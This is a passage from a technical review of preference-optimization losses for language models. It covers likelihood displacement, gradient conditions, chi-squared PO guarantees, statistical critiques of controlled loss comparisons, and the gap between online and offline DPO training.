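| Never | $(3,0)$ | $-3$ | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | $(-2,1)$ | $+3$ | 5% | 76% |

The margin has grown by 2, and with beta at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. But the model now mostly answers "Yes". "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives a direction away from negation, and moving in that direction raises the probability of "Yes" the most.

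Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was one of the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was harmless because most of that probability moved to variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results.

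For longer responses, the theory also involves the internal vectors at each token position. Razin and colleagues add these up for each response and compute a similarity score,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums for the preferred and rejected responses. A high score predicts more displacement. They ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the ranking by CHES. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses lost probability, while the groups with low scores gained. Edit distance, a simpler measure that counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

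In the most worrying experiment, which was on safety, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more unsafe requests, starting from versions already trained to refuse many. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labeled refusals as better. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

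For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. These pairs resemble "No" against "Never". Razin and colleagues found that training only on pairs of harmful responses also caused the problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The responses came from the models themselves, so using a model's own samples does not prevent displacement.

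### When does a loss push both responses down?

An early explanation was that DPO's gradients are imbalanced, but the imbalance comes largely from using probabilities instead of log probabilities. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities. If the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient for the rejected response is 100 times as large, and it grows without limit as that response's probability approaches zero. The paper concludes that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected responses. With respect to log probabilities, however, DPO's two gradients are always equal in size and never exceed beta.

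Yan and colleagues' toy experiment is more persuasive. A small network initially gave each of the eight responses in the data a probability of 12%, and each of the two responses absent from the data 2%. The preferred responses gained probability early in DPO training but later lost it to the two absent ones.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition for when a loss lowers the rejected response without lowering the preferred one. Let $d_w$ be how strongly the loss raises the preferred response's log probability, and $d_l$ how strongly it lowers the rejected response's. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of those log probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between them. Under small updates on one pair, the log probabilities change at the rates

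$$\dot a = d_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2-d_l\,\rho\,\lVert g_w\rVert\lVert g_l\rVert,\qquad \dot b = d_w\,\rho\,\lVert g_w\rVert\lVert g_l\rVert-d_l\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The gradients usually point in similar directions, because both responses are fluent answers to the same prompt, so lowering one tends to lower the other. When $\rho$ is positive, the preferred response keeps its probability and the rejected one loses probability, or at least doesn't gain any, if

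$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}\ \le\ \frac{d_w}{d_l}\ \le\ \frac1\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.6. If the two gradients are equally long, the band runs from 0.6 to 1.67. DPO's ratio $d_w/d_l$ is always 1, which is inside this band, so DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. If the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.33. DPO's ratio is then below the band, so DPO lowers the probability of both responses.

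The same is true of every loss that depends only on DPO's margin. IPO and the exponential loss also have a ratio of 1, so on a given pair they push both responses down exactly when DPO does, as long as the loss is still widening the margin. The link function changes the speed of these updates but not their direction. Other kinds of loss can have different ratios. SimPO's ratio is the rejected response's length divided by the preferred response's length, or 0.8 in the running example. Adding a fine-tuning term raises the ratio by strengthening $d_w$. Losses that score each response separately have ratios that vary during training. In Chen and colleagues' runs, some of these losses stayed within the band, but DDRO left it when training a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

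Chen and colleagues also built a correction, reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. With Mistral 7B, it raised the average score over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4% for DPO and from 16.5% to 36.3% for DDRO. The other five losses averaged about 36% with or without it, so the correction made little difference except in the two failed runs. An evaluation fault could explain part of the gain. Both failed runs had identical scores on three of the benchmarks, two of them close to random guessing, yet the DPO run solved 37.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and the DDRO run solved none. In a separate chat test with a smaller model, calibrated DPO won about 71% of comparisons.

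### A one-line change with a different guarantee

Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) differs from DPO by one term. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize drift from the reference model with the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. Where DPO uses $\log v$, with $v=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, their loss uses $v+\log v$. (It also clips very large gaps.)

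$\chi$PO behaves like DPO when $v$ is small, because the logarithm dominates. When $v$ is large, the new term dominates and penalizes further increases heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a response is always less than 10 times as likely under the optimum as under the reference model. With the KL penalty alone, it can be up to 22,000 times as likely.

This matters most for responses that the data don't cover. In Huang and colleagues' example, with 1,000 preference pairs and beta at 0.05, the reference model writes a decent response worth 0.5 half the time. It writes each of two rare responses with probability 1 in 2,000, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. All other responses are worth 0. The model is set up so that one of the rare responses must be excellent, but training has to determine which from the data. In about 13% of datasets, neither appears, so there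 is no evidence about which is better. If training then picks the wrong one, the DPO model writes that worthless response 96% of the time, while the $\chi$PO model writes it 0.5% of the time and the decent response 99%. DPO also cuts the decent response from 50% to 4%, so missing data alone causes likelihood displacement here.

Raising beta removes most of DPO's shortfall in this example. With beta at about 0.145, DPO's average reward is only 0.03 below that of always giving the decent response, though $\chi$PO's smallest gap is about a tenth of that. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail whatever its beta.

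Their theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^\star$. With high probability, and with beta chosen to suit $\pi^\star$, the shortfall in average reward is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ limits the gaps between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover $\pi^\star$. In the example, $C$ is 2 for a policy that always gives the decent response and 2,000 for one that always gives a rare response. So $\chi$PO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could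 represent, even if nobody wants that policy.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that training finds the best fit, and that the model can represent the optimum under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences. The bound is also very loose, because the factor $e^{2R}$ multiplies the required number of pairs by about 500 million when the reward range is 5. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect $\chi$PO to cope better with gaps in the data, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data to collect. Huang and colleagues' experiments compare $\chi$PO with DPO on only one summarization task, which is too narrow a test to establish its value for general assistants.

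A proof that two losses share an optimum is thus a poor guide to what training will do. DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory, but in Gopalan and colleagues' example they move the same policy in opposite directions. On any one pair, DPO and IPO move a model in the same direction until it reaches IPO's target, even though their optima differ. A proof of equal optima still helps explain why two losses train different models, because it narrows the cause to the data, the limits of the model, or the path and length of training. An experimenter can vary each of these while keeping the loss fixed.

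## What do controlled comparisons of preference losses find?

Controlled comparisons keep the starting model, data and tests the same and change only the loss. In these comparisons, most pairwise losses perform about as well as DPO once tuned, and no loss has reliably beaten it. Losses that score each response separately did worse in several comparisons. However, some of the studies are too noisy to detect gaps of several points, and results for SimPO differ sharply between studies.

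### Eight losses with the same training

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise losses (Cal-DPO, ASFT, NCA and APO-Zero), which score each response separately.

Like ORPO, ASFT originally combined preference training with fine-tuning in a single stage, and neither loss had a beta. To put them on the same footing as the others, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved fine-tuning into an earlier stage, kept only the preference terms, and added a beta. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the log-odds of the two responses, computed from per-token probabilities, the resulting losses are

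$$\text{ORPO:}\ -\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)\qquad\quad \text{ASFT:}\ -\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

Adding a separate fine-tuning stage and tuning beta both improved ORPO and ASFT. With Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's one-stage form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. Its preference term alone, applied after separate fine-tuning, scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ASFT improved less, from 14.5% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, tuning beta instead of leaving it at 1 added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On a summarization task, it added 7.0 and 43.4 points, respectively. Choosing the best of several betas, including 1, almost guarantees some gain, but luck can't account for gains as large as ASFT's.

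For the main comparison, they fine-tuned each model on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, and then trained it on UltraFeedback with each loss. They tried at least six values of beta per loss and usually three or four learning rates. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers without a judge model. The table shows each loss's best score, in percent.

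| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
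| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

The four pairwise losses score within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 with 8B models, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO scores highest, but it ranks last when scores are averaged over each loss's three best settings.

Tuning may have made these losses more alike, because the best settings make each loss push almost equally hard on every pair until the margins become very large. DPO's best beta at 8B was 0.003, far below the common setting of 0.1. At 0.1, DPO's push on a pair falls to half its initial strength once the margin reaches 11, but at 0.003 the margin must reach 366. IPO did best with beta at 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500, so its push halves once the margin reaches 250.

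The Taylor expansion described earlier predicts that IPO's best beta, in its original formula, is a quarter of DPO's. In the six combinations of model and task that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned, IPO's best beta was between a tenth and a half of DPO's. This is a closer match than in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, and it is close given that neighboring betas in the search were often a factor of five apart.

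### How solid is the pairwise advantage?

At 8B, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 more on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues report p = 0.014 for both gaps. Their test counts how many of the 70 ways of dividing eight losses into two groups of four give a gap at least as large as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70, or 0.014, and it occurs exactly when the four pairwise losses take the top four places, whatever the size of the gap. MT-Bench gave the same p-value, but the three results aren't independent because they come from the same eight models.

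Better support comes from other models, as the pairwise losses also took the top four places with Mistral 7B on both chat benchmarks and with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The pattern was weaker with smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, the gap was 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 (p = 0.057) and close to zero on MT-Bench, although the pairwise losses led by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two pointwise losses beat SimPO. On the summarization task, models trained with each of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 87% to 93% of comparisons, and the best loss was APO-Zero, which is pointwise.

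The tuning could have biased the comparison in either direction. Each AlpacaEval 2 figure is the best result from that loss's search, so a loss tested with more settings had more chances of a high score by luck. At 8B, the search covered 36 settings for NCA, 18 for DPO and 7 for SimPO. This favors the pointwise losses, which makes the pairwise losses' lead more convincing. But three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate searched, so an even lower one might have improved their results.

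The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two losses that use the same score. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, and at 8B ORPO, the pairwise loss, did 7.4 points better. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics with AlphaPO's score, which reshapes SimPO's per-token score, and with the score from the forward KL version of DPO. At 14B, the pairwise form led by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's score and by 0.9 with the forward KL score. At 7B, both leads were 0.3 points or less.

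The forward KL result also limits the paper's main conclusion, that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters most and the score is secondary. At 14B, the pairwise forward KL loss reached 28.4%, which is 4.4 points below DPO and lower than all five pointwise losses that used other scores. The conclusion holds for log ratios and log-odds, but a bad score can reduce performance more than using a pointwise loss does.

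Which loss performs best also depends on the starting model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat, the pairwise losses generally led only above 5%. At 3%, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO.

### Is prompt bias the reason?

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt bias, by which they mean the average score a model gives the responses to a single prompt. Pointwise losses depend on this average, unlike pairwise losses.

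Suppose a model scores the preferred response at 3 and the rejected one at 1, with beta at 1. A pairwise logistic loss raises the first score and lowers the second with equal strength, 0.12. ASFT raises the first with a strength of 0.05 and lowers the second with a strength of 0.73, so it mostly lowers the pair's average. According to the hypothesis, this adjustment uses capacity the model could have used to order harder pairs. An easy task leaves enough capacity for both, and a very hard task leaves too little for the adjustment to make a difference. The gap between the losses should therefore appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

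One experiment compared the losses using tiny neural networks and artificial data. Each prompt was a random number with two responses, and each response had a random quality score. For half the prompts, the experimenters shifted both scores up by 0.9. They trained networks with one to eight hidden units, 1,000 times for each configuration. Without the shift, all the losses ranked pairs equally well. With the shift, the pairwise losses ranked pairs better at three hidden units, while the differences were unclear at one unit and disappeared above four.

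This result fits the hypothesis, but the test is weak. The networks received each response's shifted score as an input, and the preferred response almost always had the higher score, so a single hidden unit is enough to rank nearly every pair correctly. The experiment shows that adjusting averages under a pointwise loss can make ranking worse. It can't show whether the capacity a pairwise loss saves would help rank hard pairs, because it includes none.

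With the real models, the pairwise losses left more prompt bias at 8B, as predicted, and the results at 3B were mixed. These results support the claim that pointwise losses remove bias, but not the claim that removing it lowers quality. There is also no independent measure of which tasks are "intermediate", so a gap of almost any size on a new task would be consistent with the hypothesis.

### Twenty variants and five seeds

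Li tested more losses with much less tuning, and did not tune them individually. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each of 20 losses, DPO and 19 others. The five runs were meant to differ only in their seed, the number that sets random choices such as the order of the data. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Li then tested the trained models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

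DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO did best, at 53.9%, and SimPO did worst, at 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO. Making 19 comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance, so Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 19, which gives 0.26%. Only SimPO's difference from DPO was significant at that threshold. Li concludes that changing the loss gains about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

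The experiment can't support a figure that precise. Scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO and about 2.2 for a typical loss. The difference between two five-run averages therefore has a standard error of

$$2.2\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\ \approx\ 1.4\text{ points}$$

With so few runs and a significance threshold of 0.26%, an observed difference has to exceed about 4.3 standard errors, or 6 points, to count as significant. The true difference has to be about 5.4 standard errors, or 7.5 points, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The design has about a 1% chance of detecting a difference of 1.0 point, not the 80% that Li states. Reaching 80% would take roughly 145 seeds per loss.

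"None of the 19 significantly beat DPO" means only that none showed an advantage of 6 points or more. ORPO's measured advantage was 4.1 points, which is larger than the gain many papers rely on when they introduce a new loss. A 95% confidence interval for that comparison alone runs from about 1 to 7 points.

The losses do seem to differ. The averages of the 18 losses other than SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest scorers, have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while seed noise alone would produce about 1.1. Li missed this by comparing each loss only with DPO, which ranked in the middle. The differences may still come from the settings, since a beta or learning rate that suits one loss may be wrong for another.

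Li's code also had a bug that made runs with different seeds see the training data in the same order. The component that shuffles the data in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer changes it, and Li's code never passed it the run's seed. The first DPO runs at 1.5B used three different seeds, and all scored exactly 51.18%. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at that size with three seeds each. The methods' ranking didn't change, but DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. At 3B, two DPO runs with the fix scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

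It is unclear how far the bug affected the 100 runs in the main experiment. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with the same loss value for every seed, which suggests that the five runs of each were copies of one another. But the results table shows a nonzero spread in accuracy for all 20. Identical models should give identical answers, because the test always took the most likely token, so the spreads for those 12 losses have no clear source. With the smaller spreads from the corrected reruns, the smallest difference that five seeds could reliably detect is about 5 points, still well above 1.

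The experiment also relied on one benchmark, which closely matched the training data. Li tested five of the 1.5B models on a harder set of competition problems, and their scores differed by at most 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. Their averages on three tests of general reasoning differed by at most 0.47 points. The choice of loss can therefore greatly affect a model's score on the task it was trained for but have little effect on other tasks.

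Even on GSM8K, a score can reflect formatting more than mathematical ability. In the main results, Li counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under this strict rule and 62.9% under a flexible rule that accepts the answer anywhere in the text. Fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%.

### Comparisons with a known judge

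Chat benchmarks add a different kind of uncertainty, because the judge's preferences may differ from those in the model's training data. A loss could fit the data perfectly and still produce a model that scores badly. Sun and colleagues avoided this by treating a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the source of all true preferences, using it both to label the training pairs and to score the finished models.

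Sun and colleagues started from fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used 120,000 prompts from real chat users. For each prompt, the model wrote several responses. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a random one became the rejected one. They chose settings on one group of prompts and tested on another, which reduces the role of luck. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting point on 1,024 test prompts.

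| Loss | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, coin-flip distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±1 to 3 points. The 70B figures come from single runs. DPO, SimPO and RPO with the coin-flip distance perform similarly, and KTO, the only pointwise loss, does clearly worse. But RPO with squared distance, which is also pairwise when it uses two responses, did no better than KTO at 8B, so being pairwise is evidently not enough to beat KTO.

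Unlike DPO and SimPO, the two RPO losses also used the sizes of the judge's scores, but this brought no measurable benefit.

A preliminary experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why a known judge is useful. During training, the judge's scores for the models rose clearly, while their MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to reveal a trend.

### A broad survey with a weak judge

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison by number of training runs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, using 17 algorithms that ranged from preference losses to classic reinforcement learning. Each algorithm had the same budget, enough to try three values for each of three settings. The tasks were summarization and helpful, harmless dialogue from a public dataset.

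The best performers were IPO, DPO, GRPO, versions of the basic reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, and best-of-N cloning, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. DPO and IPO again performed similarly, but Spangher and colleagues ran DPO on responses sampled during training, so this result doesn't directly apply to training on stored pairs. They did not test SimPO.

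The win rates can separate only very good algorithms from poor ones. They come from 200 prompts and a judge model that Spangher and colleagues estimate to be right 70% of the time. With 200 prompts, a measured win rate of 60% has an 80% chance of being distinguished from an even split. But the judge's errors pull every win rate toward 50%, so a model must actually be better on 75% of prompts to reach a measured 60%. If two algorithms had true win rates of 60% and 70%, their measured rates would differ by only 4 points on average, less than the standard error of the difference.

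The tuning was also coarser than the number of runs suggests. In about two-thirds of the published best settings, the learning rate was the lowest that Spangher and colleagues tried, so many algorithms might have done better with a lower one.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, used more benchmarks, 13 in all, covering dialogue, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness. They tested DPO and several variants in three ways: after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning, and on a model that others had already tuned to follow instructions. The methods improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning, and a small part of the training data often gave nearly the full benefit. The study is less useful for ranking the losses because it used a fixed beta and one model size, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, and had no repeated seeds, as Li adds.

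### Where the results agree

DPO is hard to beat in all the comparisons that rank the losses. Its closest competitors are other pairwise losses, and the best of these varies with the model and the test. Tang and colleagues found similar peak win rates for six link functions. Even Meng and colleagues, while introducing a competitor to DPO, observed that many DPO variants showed no advantage over standard DPO.

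The studies also partly agree that pointwise losses do worse. These losses trailed in the larger models that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained, and KTO trailed DPO at both sizes that Sun and colleagues tested. Li found no such pattern at 1.5B, where two pointwise losses, Cal-DPO and SPPO, scored more than 2 points above DPO, while APO scored 1.7 below it. This result is compatible with the weak pattern that Gorbatovski and colleagues found at 3B, and Li couldn't have detected a gap of a few points with five seeds anyway.

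### Why do the studies disagree about SimPO?

SimPO's measured advantage over DPO ranges from 6.4 points to minus 11.5. The table gives the difference on each study's own scale.

| Study | Model and test | SimPO's beta | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2 to 2.5 | +6.4 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2 to 2.5 | +3.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 1 | +0.8 |
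| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 20 | −1.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, known judge | tuned | +1.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, known judge | tuned | −2.1 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.1 | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.1 | +2.0 |

(The betas for Meng and colleagues are their general recommendation.)

Li's beta of 0.1 is a common choice for DPO, but Meng and colleagues recommend values 20 to 25 times larger for SimPO. Li writes that the variants used their published default settings, but SimPO did not. DPO multiplies beta by a difference in the log probabilities of whole responses, which can reach the hundreds, while SimPO multiplies it by a difference in average log probability per token, which is usually below 1.

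SimPO reaches its target margin when the per-token difference in log-probability equals $\gamma/\beta$, which is between 0.2 and 0.75 with the recommended settings. Li set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so the required difference was 5. The preferred response therefore had to be about 150 times as likely per token as the rejected one, a far larger ratio than any ordinary pair of fluent responses has.

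In the running example, training has widened the per-token difference between the two summaries from 0.16 to 0.28. With beta at 2 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the weight SimPO's gradient gives the pair, before multiplying by beta, falls from 0.545 to 0.485. With beta at 0.1, it falls only from 0.619 to 0.616. The loss therefore keeps widening the difference with almost the same weight as before, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the change.

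Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, saw SimPO collapse at a less extreme setting. They trained a 2.8B model on pairs of responses with similar scores. With $\beta$ at 2, SimPO won 49.5% of comparisons when $\gamma$ was 1 (a target of 0.5) and only 3.2% when $\gamma$ was 6 (a target of 3). Much of SimPO's deficit at 1.5B therefore likely comes from the settings.

Li used the same settings at 7B, so they don't explain why SimPO came first there. Li also switched at that size to LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. The switch probably isn't the reason either, because SimPO scored 6.9% at 3B both with and without LoRA.

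The scoring rule explains more, because SimPO's first place depends on how the test extracts answers. Under the strict rule, SimPO scored 85.8% at 7B and DPO 83.9%. Under the flexible rule, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which put SimPO fourth of five methods. SimPO's strict score is oddly higher than its flexible one, possibly because the flexible rule sometimes picked up a number written after the final answer. Li also trained these models before fixing the seed bug, so each model's two seeds amount to one run.

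SimPO's original lead over DPO probably shrank because DPO got better tuning. On AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO scored 22.0% and DPO 18.2% in the study by Meng and colleagues, compared with 27.7% and 26.8% in the later study by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The later study used a newer Llama, which could have helped both losses, but it also searched DPO betas down to 0.001.

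No single default beta would have made all these comparisons fair. In the searches by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's best beta ranged from 0.5 for summarization to 20 for mathematics, the highest value they tried. DPO's ranged from 0.003 to 0.1. For mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best values were 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li's shared setting of 0.1, used on a similar task, therefore matched DPO's best value but was 200 times smaller than SimPO's.

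However, tuning doesn't fully remove SimPO's deficit on GSM8K. After Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses, SimPO still trailed DPO by 4.0 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.5 points with the 14-billion-parameter model.

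## Which changes to training do alter what a model learns?

Pairwise losses differ little once tuned, but other parts of training can change a model a great deal. The evidence is strongest for the source of the training responses, followed by the choice of preference data. In controlled experiments, changing either one has moved scores by 10 points or more with the same loss. Third is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which clearly matters, though experiments disagree about the direction of its effect. Fourth is the way a method combines conflicting preferences, where the evidence comes more from proofs than from trained models. One study links the training objective to safety, but its figures partly conflict. The evidence on length normalization is the weakest.

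### Stored or fresh responses

Unlike offline training, online training keeps sampling new responses from the current model, which changes the penalty for drift even when the formula stays the same. Suppose the reference model writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, and the dataset compares only A with B. If the policy writes A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time, its margin between A and B is still zero, so an offline loss doesn't penalize the drift, although the KL divergence is 1.76. If the pairs came from the policy itself, 18% of them would compare C with another response, and half the squared margin (the term that restrains the policy in the Taylor expansion described earlier) would average 1.74.

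In their GPO experiments, Tang and colleagues tracked the offline penalty and the KL divergence during offline training on summaries. With a large beta, both rose together, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. With a small beta, the penalty grew quickly and no longer predicted the KL divergence well.

Fresh samples also improve coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that the best policy would write. If the starting model writes an excellent response once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 pairs will contain it about twice. If a first round of training raises its frequency to one in 10, the next 1,000 pairs will contain it about 200 times. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling from the improved model in this way can make learning much faster. To reduce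 the error to $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while any method limited to the starting model's responses can need a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, these terms are about 5 and 10,000, before both are multiplied by the same measure of how badly the starting model covers the target.

The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple class of policies, and an annotator who labels every new batch according to people's true preferences. The last assumption often fails because online training commonly relies on a reward model fitted to stored comparisons. Such a model can't add any information about what people want beyond what those comparisons contain.

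### What explains the gap between online and offline training?

Online training can do better than offline training even without new information. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran IPO online and offline from the same stored pairs. The offline runs trained the policy directly on those pairs. The online runs used the pairs to fit a preference model, which then labeled fresh samples from the policy. An 11-billion-parameter model provided the ground truth, both labeling the original pairs and judging the results.

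Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four tasks, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on harmlessness and chat. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, beta and number of steps for the offline runs but kept one configuration for the online runs, which favored offline training. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

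| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on the online run's data in random order | Little improvement, except on chat |
| Online data contain better responses | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare this accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
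| Losses that push rejected responses down are at fault | Imitate the preferred response instead | Gap remained, except on chat |
| The policies are too small | Scale from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

Training on the stored data in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because every update is the same. Training on the same responses and labels in random order produced a much worse policy on most tasks, though a little shuffling did no harm. So a response seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to generate it.

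The second test supports the same conclusion. The finished online policy wrote good responses, but they were very different from what the starting model would write. Training pairs worked much better when at least one response came from the starting model. Coverage still seems to be part of the explanation, because training on the shuffled online data matched online training when the loss only imitated preferred responses. Larger policies trained on those data also closed much of the gap with online training on two of three tasks.

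Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they ordered fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly and offline policies ordered 60% to 70% correctly. Offline training also caused the most likelihood displacement. A lower preference loss on stored pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model writes better.

These policies were small and are now old, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that generated the responses to the latest version. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses. The table shows some of their results in percent, with the AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for length.

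| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to fully online DPO added between 5 and 30 points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed each score by at most 8 points, lowering two and raising the third. The starting model generated the offline responses, so the gap between offline and online DPO arose because those responses became outdated as the model changed, not because they came from a different model. On mathematics, updating the response generator every 100 steps was enough to match fully online training.

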